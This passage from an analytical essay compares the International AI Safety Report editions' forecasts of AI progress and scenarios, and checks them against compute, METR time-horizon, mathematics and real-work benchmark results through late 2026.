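| Inference-time scaling | No separate treatment | A new and potentially more effective way to scale | A main source of the past year's gains | In wide use, but with no projection |
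| Expert disagreement | Whether scaling is enough or AI needs new breakthroughs | The same question, with reasoning models as a possible way around it | Whether reasoning models really reason | Which trajectory is most likely, how far AI will speed up its own development, and whether gains will spread beyond mathematics and code |

### From speeds to end states

Neither of the first two editions defines "slow", "rapid" or "extremely rapid". An official who read in January 2025 that progress might be rapid couldn't tell whether AI in 2030 would be able to complete a day's work or a month's work on its own. Although the 2025 Report describes each speed with only an adverb, it already calls the three speeds "scenarios" and advises policymakers to take them into account.

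The 2026 scenarios are much easier to picture because they describe what AI could do in 2030. Their pathways describe what would have to happen first, such as a fall in investment or a solution to AI's poor memory.

In the foreword, Bengio explains that the team drew on the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to offer "more specific scenarios and forecasts", which would help policymakers understand the range of possible outcomes despite the uncertainty. The introduction to the 2026 Report lists the scenarios and forecasts among several changes meant to make the document more useful and accessible. Both passages justify the change by what readers need, and neither suggests that AI had become easier to predict.

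The institute's surveys also give numbers for AI's abilities. For example, experts gave a 50% chance that AI would solve 55% of the undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems by 2027. Earlier editions gave numbers only for inputs such as compute, and the 2025 Report acknowledged that it was unclear how those would translate into better capabilities.

The change may also be partly due to new lead writers. Daniel Privitera was the lead writer of the first two editions, and Clare and Prunkl took over for the First Key Update and the 2026 Report.

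The range of possibilities widened at the low end. The Interim Report includes "slow" progress and mentions experts who expected a slowdown, but it doesn't list a complete halt as a possibility. The 2026 Report does, even though AI had improved a great deal in the meantime. The most likely explanation is the OECD's method, because a set of scenarios is supposed to include the plausible extremes.

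The change also has a drawback, because all four scenarios describe 2030, whereas the older range covered "the coming months and years". A government that wants to know what to expect in 2027 has to rely on the FrontierMath forecast and the extrapolated task lengths, which are mostly about mathematics and software.

### Why the figures are hard to compare

The projected growth in compute by 2030 fell from 10,000-fold in the summary boxes of the 2025 Report to 125-fold in those of the 2026 Report. Most of this 80-fold difference comes from the starting point. The older figure starts from the largest models of 2023, and the newer one presumably starts from those of 2025, which were already about 25 times larger than GPT-4.

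Measured from GPT-4, the 125-fold increase becomes about 3,100-fold, roughly a third of the 2025 projection. The main text's 3,000-fold increase becomes about 75,000-fold, more than seven times that projection. Whether the later edition projects more or less compute growth than the 2025 edition therefore depends on which of its two figures one accepts.

The history also helps to explain the third figure, the 10,000-fold increase in the 2026 technical supplement. The 2025 Report has compute growing fourfold a year and argues that chip production can support the 10,000-fold increase this implies by 2030. The 2026 Report raises the growth rate to fivefold a year in its main text, but its supplement reprints the 2025 paragraph on chips almost word for word, including the claim that existing growth rates imply a 10,000-fold increase. The supplement disagrees with the main text because its figure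 is based on the 2025 growth rate.

The later editions kept other old material too. All three editions include an estimate that AI will use about as much electricity as Austria or Finland in 2026, although the last came out after 2026 had begun.

The efficiency figures are also misleading because the two editions' ranges seem to measure different things. The increase from 1.5- to 3-fold a year in the Interim Report to 2- to 6-fold in the 2026 Report does not necessarily mean that researchers had begun to find better algorithms twice as fast. Bengio reports that efficiency rose tenfold every two to five years in fields such as image recognition, game-playing and language, which is 1.6- to 3.2-fold a year, so the Interim Report's range probably reflects differences between fields. The 2026 range is the statistical uncertainty in a single study of language models.

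The estimate of efficiency gains for language models alone has hardly changed. Both the Interim Report and the 2025 Report state that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months, which is roughly a threefold gain in efficiency each year. The 2026 Report's central estimate is also roughly threefold.

The apparent jump from "3- to 20-fold" to "27-fold" by the end of 2026 comes mostly from different start dates. Tripling every year gives 27-fold growth if counted from the end of 2023, but about 18-fold if counted from May 2024, when the Interim Report came out, which is near the top of the earlier range.

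### The late note on o3

The text of the 2025 Report was completed on 5 December 2024. Before it was published, OpenAI announced test results for o3, a reasoning model that scored far higher than its predecessors on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science. Bengio added a two-page chair's note at the front, and footnotes in the summaries and the section on future capabilities refer to it.

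In the note, Bengio admitted that until recently he had thought one of these results, a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning, was out of reach. The results were evidence that the pace of progress "may remain high or even accelerate". They also suggested that inference-time scaling could overcome some of the limits of earlier models. Bengio pointed to R1, released that January by the Chinese company DeepSeek, as a sign that the extra cost of each answer would fall.

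The note in the 2025 Report favours faster progress slightly more than section 1.3 does, which still presents slow progress as one of three possibilities supported by evidence. Keeping that possibility was reasonable, since one set of benchmark scores couldn't rule out a slowdown and nobody outside OpenAI knew how well o3 handled open-ended work.

The episode also showed how quickly an annual report could go out of date, a problem the Key Updates addressed more neatly than a last-minute note. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, the report team's article in Transformer accompanying the first update, says that reasoning models had gone from a recent development with uncertain implications to "background infrastructure" that millions of people used daily.

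The First Key Update attributes most of the year's gains to reasoning training and inference-time scaling rather than larger models. It adds that initial training still mattered, since the four largest models to date came out in 2025.

It also reports that the 50% time horizon had risen from 18 minutes to more than two hours in a year, so it doubled at least every four and a half months. A few months later, Bengio and colleagues projected task lengths to 2030 using the slower seven-month doubling time, an average over six years. The choice is defensible because a long average is less sensitive to a single burst of progress.

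### From the scaling debate to bottlenecks and feedback loops

The Interim Report's discussion of the future focuses on whether more compute and data, along with refinements to existing methods, would be enough for further progress. Some researchers thought past gains reflected real improvements in understanding and reasoning. They expected that much more compute, and perhaps a few moderate innovations, could produce AI that performs at a broadly human level on most cognitive tasks.

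Sceptics replied that deep learning lacked essential parts of intelligence, such as causal reasoning, common sense and the ability to form abstractions from a few examples. If they were right, AI needed conceptual breakthroughs, which are rare and hard to predict. A breakthrough might also take years to have much effect, because companies have built their software and equipment around existing methods.

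The 2025 Report cites evidence for both sides. When researchers inserted irrelevant sentences into primary-school mathematics problems, the accuracy of a preview version of OpenAI's o1 fell by 17.5%, which suggests that it partly relied on familiar patterns. Yet AI had also done well on olympiad problems whose solutions it couldn't have memorised. The Report adds that reasoning models offer a new kind of scaling, which might overcome the old limitations or drive progress if larger training runs stop improving models.

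By October 2025, the dispute was about the reasoning models themselves. The First Key Update cites one study in which the models failed above a certain level of complexity even when they had enough computation, and another in which scores fell by up to 65% after researchers reworded the questions.

Section 1.3 of the 2026 Report no longer has a separate discussion of whether scaling is enough. The question had probably become too vague, because "scaling" could now mean a larger model, more reinforcement learning or more computation per answer, and any of these might work while another failed. The sceptics' view that scaling is not enough now appears mainly as a pathway in which existing methods hit fundamental limits and progress stalls.

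This treatment is more useful for planning, but it leaves out much of the argument. The section doesn't discuss causal reasoning or common sense, so readers learn that AI might hit a limit but not why some researchers have expected one for years. It does name some current weaknesses, such as the inability to learn new skills reliably, but doesn't explain whether deep learning could overcome them.

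The account of bottlenecks, by contrast, became more detailed and confident. The May 2024 edition cited a data centre with a 960-megawatt power supply, enough for a training run about 100 times the size of GPT-4's. It warned that growth at the same pace for more than a few years would require more power. The largest technology companies had enough cash to make training runs 100 to 1,000 times larger, but going further would be harder to finance.

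Epoch AI's study of the limits to scaling came out that August, and the 2025 Report used it to conclude that growth could probably continue until 2030. The 2026 Report keeps this conclusion but raises the estimate of the power that the largest runs of 2030 would need from 1–5 gigawatts to 4–16. It drops the 2025 Report's warning that moving data between chips might prevent extremely large runs. It also discusses money as the first bottleneck, whereas the 2025 Report had included it as one item on a list.

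The possibility that AI could speed up its own development gets a short paragraph in the Interim Report and becomes one of the main uncertainties in the 2026 Report. The Interim Report mentions that developers used language models to write code and select training data, and concludes only that the effect on progress was becoming harder to predict. The 2025 Report adds early experiments but notes that the effect had received little study. In the 2026 Report, positive feedback loops appear in the summary box, the forecasters' estimates and the fastest scenario, although the report still describes the evidence as minimal.

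### What stayed the same

All three full reports present several possible futures without choosing between them, though for slightly different reasons. The 2024 report notes that there was no agreed method for predicting the pace of progress. The 2025 report goes further and states that both the available evidence and expert opinion supported each of its three possible speeds of progress. The 2026 report finds little consensus among experts about which trajectory is most likely.

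The Interim Report is the most informative edition about how confident experts were in that disagreement. Its summary states that some experts considered a slowdown by far the most likely outcome, while others considered extremely rapid progress possible or likely. The summary of the 2025 Report states only that each speed has support among experts.

The International AI Safety Report has assessed recent progress more readily than it has forecast future progress. In PR Newswire's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, Bengio says capabilities had evolved "rapidly and consistently" over the previous nine months. The 2026 Report likewise finds that events since January 2025 had mostly matched the "rapid" trajectories in the previous edition, but neither assessment was turned into a forecast.

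The 2026 Report leans slightly towards continued progress. According to its introduction, most experts expect AI to keep improving, which would make "progress stalls" a minority view. But section 1.3, 18 pages later, presents that scenario and the other three as equally plausible.

Government policy is missing from the projections in every edition. The Interim Report and the 2025 Report both acknowledge that regulation could affect the pace of progress and state that they will not discuss how. Section 1.3 of the 2026 Report mentions export controls and conflicting national rules as possible barriers, but does not explain why policy is absent from the scenario pathways. Leaving policy out fits awkwardly with the series' repeated message that the decisions of governments and societies will determine what happens.

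## How well have the projections held up so far?

By December 2026, AI had progressed faster in software and mathematics than the 2026 Report or the OECD paper projected. No known training run has reached the size the earlier editions projected for the end of the year, though companies may have trained larger models than they have disclosed. The best systems still fall well short of people on work that needs judgement.

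### Training compute

The Interim Report projected that the largest models at the end of 2026 would take 40 to 100 times as much training compute as the largest of 2023. The 2025 Report put the figure at about 100 times. If the baseline is GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the projected range is 8 × 10²⁶ to 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

In July 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 25 times GPT-4's compute, which is below the low end of the range. Google's Gemini Ultra, announced in December 2023, probably took more than twice as much compute as GPT-4, so the increase from Gemini Ultra to Grok 4 is only about tenfold.

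Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and developers publish little about the models they have trained since. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, with a 90% interval from fourfold to sixfold. If compute grew at that rate from Grok 4 onward, the largest training run would reach 4 to 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2026, or 200 to 370 times GPT-4's compute. Either some developer has trained a model far larger than Grok 4 without saying so, or growth in the largest runs has slowed.

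The hardware for a larger run probably exists. Forecasts put OpenAI's power capacity at 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, 25 to 30 times what it had at the end of 2023. More efficient chips and longer training could plausibly provide the remaining three- to fourfold increase needed for a run 100 times the size of GPT-4's. OpenAI may have preferred to use those chips for experiments and paying customers.

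The shortfall in compute is weak evidence against any of the scenarios, because AI's abilities rose quickly during a year in which the largest known training run did not grow.

### Software tasks and the end of the stall

METR's measurements of the time horizon have risen much faster than the OECD's curves.

| Model | METR's estimate published | Horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes (3 hours 34 minutes on the revised tasks) |
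| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours (95% interval 5.3 to 66) |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About one working week |

The last row comes from METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays the figure from The Information, without a success rate or an error range. If the figure is a 50% horizon like the others, it equals about 40 hours of work.

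The error range is probably wide. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, adds that the best models had nearly exhausted METR's old task set, which had few very long tasks. METR added its warning about measurements above 16 hours in May, on the day it posted its result for Anthropic's Mythos preview. The November update includes much longer tasks, but METR estimated how long people would need for them, and those estimates could be wrong.

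The next table shows where the OECD's software curves stand in November 2026, twelve months after their apparent starting date. The middle column uses the OECD's starting point for GPT-5, 137 minutes. The last column uses METR's revised figure, 214 minutes, and is the fairer comparison.

| Scenario | Horizon from the OECD's start | Horizon from the revised start |
|---|---|---|
| Stalls | 4.6 hours | 7.1 hours |
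| Slows | 6.8 hours | 10.7 hours |
| Continues | 7.5 hours | 11.7 hours |
| Accelerates | 7.9 hours | 12.3 hours |

A 40-hour working week is more than three times the highest number in the table. Even from the revised starting point, the "progress accelerates" curve doesn't reach 40 hours until September 2027.

The horizon has therefore passed the ceiling in "progress stalls", which Hobbs and colleagues round down to four hours. Claude Opus 4.5 was slightly above it before their paper came out, and the whole interval for Claude Opus 4.6 lies above it. On the revised tasks, the ceiling rises to 7.1 hours, which is within the interval for Claude Opus 4.6, so the February result alone didn't show that the horizon had passed it. The November result does, unless it is more than five times too high. The largest correction METR has considered, a 60% cut to allow for errors in human times, would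 still leave a horizon of 16 hours.

The 80% horizon is also ahead of schedule. Bengio and colleagues projected that by 2027 AI would complete tasks of several hours with 80% success, and the Mythos preview reached 3.1 hours in May 2026. The OECD's "progress continues" curve reaches that level in mid-2027. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about five times its 80% horizon. If GPT-6 Astra has the same ratio, it can complete tasks of seven or eight hours with 80% success. In the spring, the median superforecaster expected AI to reach eight hours in 2028, and the median expert gave even odds of reaching it by 2030.

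Some forecasters came closer. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours. The trend since 2019 pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours. By early March, Cotra already considered the forecast much too conservative.

A later plateau is still possible. Hobbs and colleagues mention that AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then stop, and a year of fast progress is consistent with that path. But a plateau would now leave AI at a much higher level than the one they described. If the horizon for software tasks stayed at today's 40 hours, it would be not far below the 58 hours that the "progress slows" curve reaches by mid-2030.

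Reaching the "progress continues" figure of 585 hours by mid-2030 also requires slower progress than it did before. Growing from 40 hours to 585 takes just under four doublings, and about 43 months remain. Progress could slow to one doubling every 11 months, three times as long as Faisal reports for recent models, and AI would still reach 585 hours by mid-2030. Adjusting the target for the revised tasks shortens the required doubling time to between nine and ten months.

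### Is progress continuing or accelerating?

The "progress accelerates" scenario is defined by each doubling taking less time than the last. Its curve is low mainly because its doublings start at seven months, so a horizon far above the curve does not show that doublings are getting shorter.

Steady growth can explain the November result. In its January revision, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 131 days since 2023. Starting from GPT-5's 214 minutes in August 2025 and doubling every 131 days gives 43 hours in November 2026, about a working week. On this view, growth has not sped up since 2023, and the OECD erred by extending the slower average since 2019.

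The newest doubling time, 3.6 months or about 110 days, is shorter again. This might be the start of an acceleration, but the confidence interval for the earlier 131-day estimate extends down to 107 days, and METR has changed its tasks since then. Press coverage makes the change harder to judge. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months as the doubling time in METR's original plot, although the original headline figure was seven. A reader relying on the article would see hardly any change, even though 3.6 months is about half the original figure.

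Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis removes one reason to doubt the recent gains. It found that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are barely harder for AI, but the rise in time horizons from GPT-5's few hours to a working week happened well above that range. Their data don't include the longest new tasks, so the link between length and difficulty could change again for those tasks.

The best evidence for acceleration is METR's assessment of Anthropic, which found that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes this to mean that progress is several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI development. Mowshowitz adds that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems develop their own successors, less than a year away.

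That reading holds only if the acceleration compounds, but a single step up to a faster pace would fit the same data. METR acknowledges that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. The doubling also applies to only one company, and METR's estimate for the whole industry was a factor of 1.4.

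Time horizon measurements won't show soon whether the doublings are speeding up. If the horizon keeps doubling every 131 days from 43 hours, it would reach about 370 hours at the end of 2027. If each doubling instead came 10% faster than the last, it would reach about 490 hours. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spanned a factor of 12. To distinguish 370 hours from 490, METR would have to measure nine-week tasks far more precisely than it measured twelve-hour ones.

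### Mathematics

The experts in section 1.3 gave even odds that AI would solve 55% of the undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems by 2027 and 75% by 2030. These forecasts are hard to compare with GPT-5's score of about 25%, which covers the full set. Bengio and colleagues divide that set into olympiad, graduate and research problems, with no undergraduate level. The forecasts presumably concern an easier selection, on which GPT-5 would have scored higher.

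The scores rose quickly at first. In December 2025, four months after GPT-5 came out, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 scored about 40% on the main set of problems. OpenAI ran that test itself, so part of the increase may reflect a different set-up.

AI has since solved much harder problems than any in the benchmark. In October 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. A committee of outside experts accepted the proof in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and others, November 2026). In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem.

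It would be surprising if the best systems of December 2026 scored below 55% on undergraduate-level questions, and a score of 75% looks likely too. But these proofs aren't equivalent to a FrontierMath score, because a system that uses an enormous amount of computation on one problem isn't comparable to a public model that answers hundreds of questions under fixed limits.

An early pass wouldn't show that the experts were bad forecasters either. They gave a 50% chance, so they expected to be too pessimistic about half the time. Judging them fairly would take many such forecasts.

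The proofs do contradict another part of the 2026 Report. Section 1.2 lists five things that most experts agreed AI could not do. One is solving mathematics and science problems that need novel insight or long chains of combined reasoning. The mathematics part of that item was out of date within ten months.

Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026) describes an AI-generated proof about matrix multiplication, a basic operation in computing. It shows that the number of steps needed to multiply two large n-by-n matrices grows as n^2.25. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, so the AI can't simply have assembled the answer people already believed. The objection that AI is recombining human ideas is therefore much weaker here than for OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof, where the Yang–Mills committee complained that OpenAI had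 not properly credited the earlier work the proof relies on.

Some of the OECD's interviewees thought that current designs fundamentally limit AI's creativity, while others expected more reinforcement learning and longer tasks to produce original work. The second group was right about mathematics, where software can check a proof. It is still unclear whether the same training produces original work in fields without such a check.

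### Projects that take days

The Remote Labor Index is a reasonable test of another item on the list, carrying out multi-day projects independently. It gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and others introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours.

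Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. AI can now do some of these projects, but a client couldn't rely on it, since nearly three in five results would be worse than a professional's.

The same announcement gives GPT-6 Astra about 21%, which is hard to reconcile with a horizon of a working week. A model with a 40-hour horizon should complete about three-quarters of 11.5-hour tasks if its success curve is as steep as GPT-5's. The most likely explanation is that the freelance projects include work such as design and video, which METR's software tasks don't cover, and that clients' standards are harder to meet than automatic tests. Readers who take "a week of work" to mean any kind of work will greatly overestimate what such a model can do.

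### Where progress looks slower

METR's November update included tasks that need judgement, and AI did poorly on them. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist in the 2026 Report's writing group, welcomed the new kind of test and was not surprised by the results.

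In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch would expect of an employee, including the two that lead the Epoch Capabilities Index. One research group's standard is a narrow test, and a pass-or-fail result can hide a lot of improvement, but the result does show that a top benchmark score still doesn't guarantee dependable work.

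*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of tasks that AI completes with 80% success inside OpenAI and Google with estimates based on benchmark scores. The benchmark estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

A constant 33-fold gap would only delay the curves by about five doublings, or 22 months at the rate since 2023. Familiarity with the code also explains some of the gap. METR found that outsiders took 5 to 18 times as long as experienced maintainers to fix problems in METR's own code, and company staff are insiders.

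Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts. If that continued, the trend in software tasks would become a steadily worse guide to real work. But four months is a short period, and Naam converted general benchmark scores into time horizons instead of using METR's direct measurements. Staff may also have been handing over harder tasks by October.

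Vision is another weak point. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and others at Google tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right on every repeated attempt and on close variants of the question. Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text.

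The researchers built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong, so it exaggerates how often AI fails in ordinary use. It is better evidence about reliability. An assistant that succeeds 97% of the time on each of 20 independent steps would get all 20 right only about 54% of the time. The limited help from extra reasoning also matters for the scenarios, because reasoning training has produced much of the recent progress elsewhere.

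The OECD's interviewees expected mathematics and programming to advance faster than open-ended tasks. They were right, though the software curves in the same paper turned out far too low.

The other three items on the 2026 Report's list are much harder to check from these results: avoiding false statements with very high reliability, doing useful physical work such as household chores, and performing as well in languages with little online text as in others. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States but only 12% about Ethiopia. They also describe robots that could follow an instruction such as "clean the kitchen" in a controlled setting but coped badly with unusual objects and unexpected events. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not show whether AI has improved in either area.

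A government could therefore face AI that is ahead of the "progress accelerates" scenario in software but still at the "progress slows" level in robotics. Of the OECD's twelve descriptions, Digital-Only AI is the closest match.
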